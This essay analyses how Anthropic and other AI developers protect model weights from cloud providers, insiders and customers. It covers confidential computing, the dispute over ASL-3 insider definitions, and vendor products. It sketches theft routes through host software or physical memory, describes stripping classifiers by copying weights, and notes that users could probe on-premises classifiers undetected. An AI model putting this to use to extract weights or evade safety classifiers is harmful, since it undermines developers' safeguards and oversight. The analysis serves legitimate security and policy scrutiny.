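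It also lists ten notable controls. A second employee must approve access to the weights. Staff computers run only approved software, and staff log in from approved devices using hardware keys. People with privileged cloud access must log in again every hour. The other controls limit outgoing data, separate networks, keep weights out of unapproved storage, reject sensitive operations from unknown locations and watch for unusual activity.

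These controls mostly protect against someone who gains access through Anthropic's accounts, devices or staff. They would protect much less against the cloud provider. The storage restrictions, for example, rely on policy features that the provider operates.

Confidential computing isn't among the ten listed controls. Anthropic may still use it, since the list covers only a small part of its controls and Anthropic removed some details for safety reasons. But the list doesn't show that hardware isolation protects Claude's weights.

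Anthropic's promises have also become less specific. Earlier versions of the policy listed required controls, but Anthropic came to regard these lists as too rigid. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, relies more on public goals and regular risk reports. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic promises to keep its protections at least as rigorous as they are now, but says it can't guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

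### A growing incentive to steal weights

Anthropic published its second risk report in August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers remain out of scope. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop them. The report lists the same kinds of controls as in February, but withholds caveats about six of the ten without identifying which six.

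Anthropic gives three reasons why protecting weights will get harder. It is adding servers from several providers, some with less mature security than others. Attackers may also improve faster than defences. And each measure that makes the model harder to misuse through its normal interface makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

Two of Anthropic's models illustrate the last point. Claude Fable 5 is generally available, while Claude Mythos 5 is open only to invited users because of its skill at cyberattacks. According to ai.rud.is, the two have identical weights. Fable 5 is safer to release only because classifiers block more of its dangerous uses. Anyone who copied the weights from a Fable 5 server would therefore have Mythos 5 without the classifiers.

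A developer can reduce the number of exposed copies of a model's weights by not releasing the model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos and doesn't plan to release it. The weights of such a model don't have to be on the servers that handle customers' requests. But they may still be on rented hardware, and a thief would gain more from them than from the weights of a less powerful model.

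People can still misuse a model whose weights are protected. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained an Anthropic API key. According to ai.rud.is, the key gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks. They never had the weights, so Anthropic could cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

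### What Anthropic plans

In February 2026, Anthropic planned to start one to three ambitious security projects by April. According to its *Previous goals*, one candidate was an analysis of whether it could adopt confidential computing throughout a model's research and development. That would also have covered training, where weights are first created and usually lack this protection.

In April, Anthropic chose two other projects: a small trial of extreme security practices, including isolated networks, and a way to prove that a model's output came from a particular set of weights. Anthropic may still be studying confidential computing, but it didn't make that a public goal.

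In May, Anthropic wrote that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October 19 that year, it had built prototypes to test how much the restrictions would slow its staff down, and said it planned to run inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". It had given less attention to the accompanying physical security. This kind of isolation can stop an intruder from reaching the servers over the network, but it doesn't by itself stop the operator from reading the servers' memory.

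The project on verifying outputs produced a prototype that runs on Anthropic's live service. It is meant to detect whether somebody has secretly modified or replaced the model. Like attestation, it gives evidence about what is running, but it doesn't hide the weights, and it wouldn't detect a thief copying them, because copying doesn't change the outputs.

In October 2026, Anthropic also added data centre security and platform security to its main security goal, which it aims to largely meet by July 2027. It said it made the change because it is building more of its own data centres and running more of its models on bare metal, meaning whole servers without the cloud provider's virtual machine software.

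In its own data centre, Anthropic doesn't have to trust a cloud provider, but it has to guard the building and vet the staff itself. On a rented bare-metal server, it doesn't depend on the provider's hypervisor in the same way, but the provider still controls the hardware. Confidential computing could therefore still help protect the weights from Anthropic's own staff in the first case and from the provider's staff in the second.

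Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. The SL5 draft calls for the strongest protection when models approach that capability, but Anthropic's target date for its main security goal is several months after early 2027.

### Are cloud providers' staff insiders?

ASL-3 excludes some insiders from the threats it covers, so the definition of an insider matters. Anthropic serves Claude directly and through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Azure. All three cloud companies have access to the servers, and because they also develop AI models, they have a possible motive to copy a competitor's weights.

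Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) argues that Anthropic had promised protection it couldn't provide. The policy in force at the time, version 2.2, listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers that ASL-3 had to stop, and made no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Claude was available in many cloud regions, which suggested that its weights were in many ordinary data centres. If a senior executive at one of the three cloud companies ordered the theft of the weights, a team could get physical access to a server, alter the access records or secretly redirect a new copy of the model to another machine. Habryka believed that a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty.

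He also read the policy's exception for "insiders" as covering people who work at Anthropic, so staff at another company wouldn't count. The exception for about ten groups with state-level resources didn't seem to apply either. If it covered companies like Amazon and Google, he argued, it would have to cover far more than ten organisations.

Habryka's complaint was more about the promise than the risk. He didn't consider Anthropic's use of these data centres especially reckless, and he wasn't sure whether good security at Anthropic was good or bad for the world. He estimated about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of the theft, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year.

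Clinton replied that Anthropic extended ASL-3 protection to every environment where it deployed its models, including cloud platforms, and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later added in a brief message that a May 2025 policy change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said at first that this change put the whole scenario out of scope. He thought a US government definition of insider threats supported his reading. He also doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft at the current level of AI. His main concern was terrorists and other small groups, and he thought security against most opportunistic attackers was enough to keep the weights from such groups.

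The disagreement then turned to what "access" means. The policy defined a sophisticated insider as one who has, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights". Habryka estimated that this definition would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people if it included the providers' staff, whereas he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he didn't think thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. Habryka answered that a thief needs only a way to reach the machine, not authorisation.

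Karnofsky later narrowed his position, saying he had meant people with authorised access to the weights themselves. He couldn't explain why the policy referred to systems. On this reading, a technician who can touch the server but isn't authorised to access the weights is within the scope of ASL-3. Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, though he said he didn't know all the details of how it had checked its partners.

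This clarification makes the dispute easier to resolve. If ASL-3 excludes everyone at a provider who can reach the servers, Anthropic hasn't broken its promise, but the promise is much weaker than most readers would assume. If ASL-3 includes the technicians, Anthropic needs to show that they can't get the weights.

### Could a provider copy the weights?

Habryka probably put too much weight on physical access. If a provider ran Claude on GPUs without confidential mode, its management would need only a few engineers with control of the host's software to get the weights, without opening a server. Confidential mode would block this route, but not the physical attacks on main memory and attestation.

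Others in the discussion defended the providers. One cited Amazon's Nitro System and NCC Group's favourable review of it. Another noted that Amazon also runs clouds for classified US government data. A version of Claude for national security work runs in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, but Amazon also serves Claude from its ordinary clouds.

The defence is convincing against a single dishonest technician, who would have to get past the access controls and the other staff. It is much weaker against the scenario Habryka described, in which the company's own management orders the theft, because AWS writes the Nitro software and could change it. Anthropic's main protection in that case is the consequences the provider would face if caught, including lawsuits, possible prosecution and the loss of other customers' trust. Karnofsky may well be right that these consequences are severe enough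 for now, but they are a deterrent rather than a technical barrier.

The dispute over wording is still open. Karnofsky said he would push for the next version of the policy to be clearer. The February 2026 risk report again defines sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process weights, and doesn't specify whether they can work for a provider. It also lists corporate espionage among the threats that ASL-3 should stop, so it keeps both statements that Habryka found hard to reconcile. RAND's report on weight security doesn't resolve the question either, because it mentions company employees only as an example of insiders, and the term could include others.

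Anthropic could settle the meaning in one sentence, by saying which of its providers' staff it counts as insiders and roughly how many there are. The factual question needs evidence about the servers at each provider:

- whether confidential mode is on, or what replaces it on chips that don't have it
- who runs the key management service and checks the attestation reports
- whether one provider employee, or a small group, can change the host's software without Anthropic noticing
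- whether an independent team with physical access to an ordinary server can extract test weights from it

Publishing all this could help attackers, which is probably why Clinton wouldn't discuss it. An outside reviewer could examine the evidence privately and publish only the conclusion. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its policy has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, to request external reviews of risk reports. Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company. These reviewers or evaluators could examine the providers if Anthropic gave them access to the relevant contracts and systems.

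### What the cloud providers offer

The evidence that confidential GPUs are available is much better than the evidence that leading developers use them. Chrapek and colleagues ran speed tests in Microsoft's cloud, and Wang and colleagues ran them in Google's, which confirms that customers can rent this protection. The tests don't show whether Claude, Gemini or any other large closed model uses it.

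Of the three cloud providers discussed here, AWS comes closest to describing attested protection of weights in a working service, with Mantle, the system that serves models on Bedrock. A model owner still has to trust AWS as a company.

### Systems that protect users' data

Some of the largest confidential AI systems are built to protect what users type rather than the model weights. The best-known is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. The user's device encrypts each request so that only servers running approved software can read it. Apple publishes the software for outside researchers to inspect, and devices won't send data to a server whose software isn't in a public log.

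Apple designed and runs these servers, and when it announced the system it used its own models on them, so it had no outside operator to hide the weights from. The restrictions on its administrators may also make the weights harder to steal, but Apple's promise concerns users' data.

In 2025, Meta announced a similar system, Private Processing, for AI features in WhatsApp. Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models on its own TPUs. These systems suggest that large companies can run attested AI services for many users. But they don't let another developer run secret weights on Meta's or Google's hardware without trusting that company.

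Smaller firms such as Tinfoil also sell private inference. When they run openly published models, their services provide no evidence of how well the same servers would hide a secret model from the operator.

### Closed models on customers' servers

The clearest commercial reason to hide weights from an operator is to run a closed model on the customer's own servers. Nvidia's reference architecture describes customers who want to keep sensitive data in an environment they control, rely less on pay-per-use services, and make their costs more predictable. But the model's developer risks losing the weights if it hands them over.

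Nvidia compares the options as follows:

| How the customer uses the model | Protects the developer's weights | Keeps data under the customer's control |
|---|---|---|
| Through the developer's online service | Yes | No |
| Open weights on the customer's servers | No | Yes |
| Closed weights on the customer's servers with confidential computing | Yes | Yes |

The "yes" for weights in the last row needs a qualification, because the customer is in the best position to attack the hardware. Confidential computing makes deliberate theft more expensive and harder to explain as an accident, which may deter a company that wants to keep its licence and reputation. But that deterrent is a weak reason to trust a customer with a model whose theft would be dangerous.

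Nvidia calls the architecture "proven" and presents it as a way for frontier developers to deliver their latest models. Its example uses an operating system from Canonical, the maker of Ubuntu Linux, and key management from Fortanix, a security company. Nvidia's introduction doesn't name a frontier developer that delivers its models this way, so it is better evidence that the components work together than that there is a market for them.

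In April 2025, Google and Nvidia said that Gemini models would run on customers' premises on Blackwell servers with confidential computing. Google is the most prominent developer to have committed to such a product. The announcement doesn't establish how well the product would protect the weights from a customer who attacked the hardware, or whether Google offers its most capable models in this form.

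Privacy also makes it harder for developers of dangerous models to detect some attacks. In Nvidia's design, the developer doesn't see the prompts or answers. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. A developer can't look for these attacks in data that never leaves the customer's servers.

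The developer could put its safety classifiers inside the protected environment with the model. Anthropic's idea of a loader that refuses requests that a classifier hasn't signed would work similarly. The classifiers could block individual dangerous requests, but a patient user could test them repeatedly without the developer noticing. The developer might also have the software count suspicious requests and report only the total, although the customer would have to agree and could disconnect the server from the network.

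A company such as Anthropic therefore has reasons besides the risk of theft to keep its strongest models off customers' premises. Older or more specialised models are better suited to on-premises deployment, because they are less dangerous and the developer loses less if a customer breaks the protection.

### Strength of the public evidence

The table starts with working services and products and moves towards plans and recommendations. Systems that mainly protect users' data come last because they provide little information about hiding weights from an operator.

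| Organisation | Best public evidence | Type of evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (AWS) | Mantle, with signed measurements for the parts that handle weights | Deployment, by its own account | Protection from AWS itself |
| Microsoft | Confidential H100 servers that outside researchers have used | Available product | Use for leading closed models |
| Google | Confidential H100 servers that outside researchers have used, and Gemini for customers' premises | Available product and a product announcement | Protection on TPUs, and resistance to an attack by the customer |
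| Nvidia | Confidential GPUs and a reference architecture for closed models | Available product and technical guidance | Which frontier developers use the architecture |
| Anthropic | Loader design, public security controls and plans for isolated inference | Research, recommendation and commitments to other controls | Whether any hardware isolation hides Claude's weights from cloud providers |
| OpenAI | Its 2024 call for accelerators that receive encrypted weights | Recommendation | How far its own servers meet the goal |
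| Apple | Private Cloud Compute | Deployment for users' privacy | Little bearing on weights, since Apple runs the servers |
| Meta | Private Processing for WhatsApp | Announced system for users' privacy | Little bearing on weights, since Meta runs the service |
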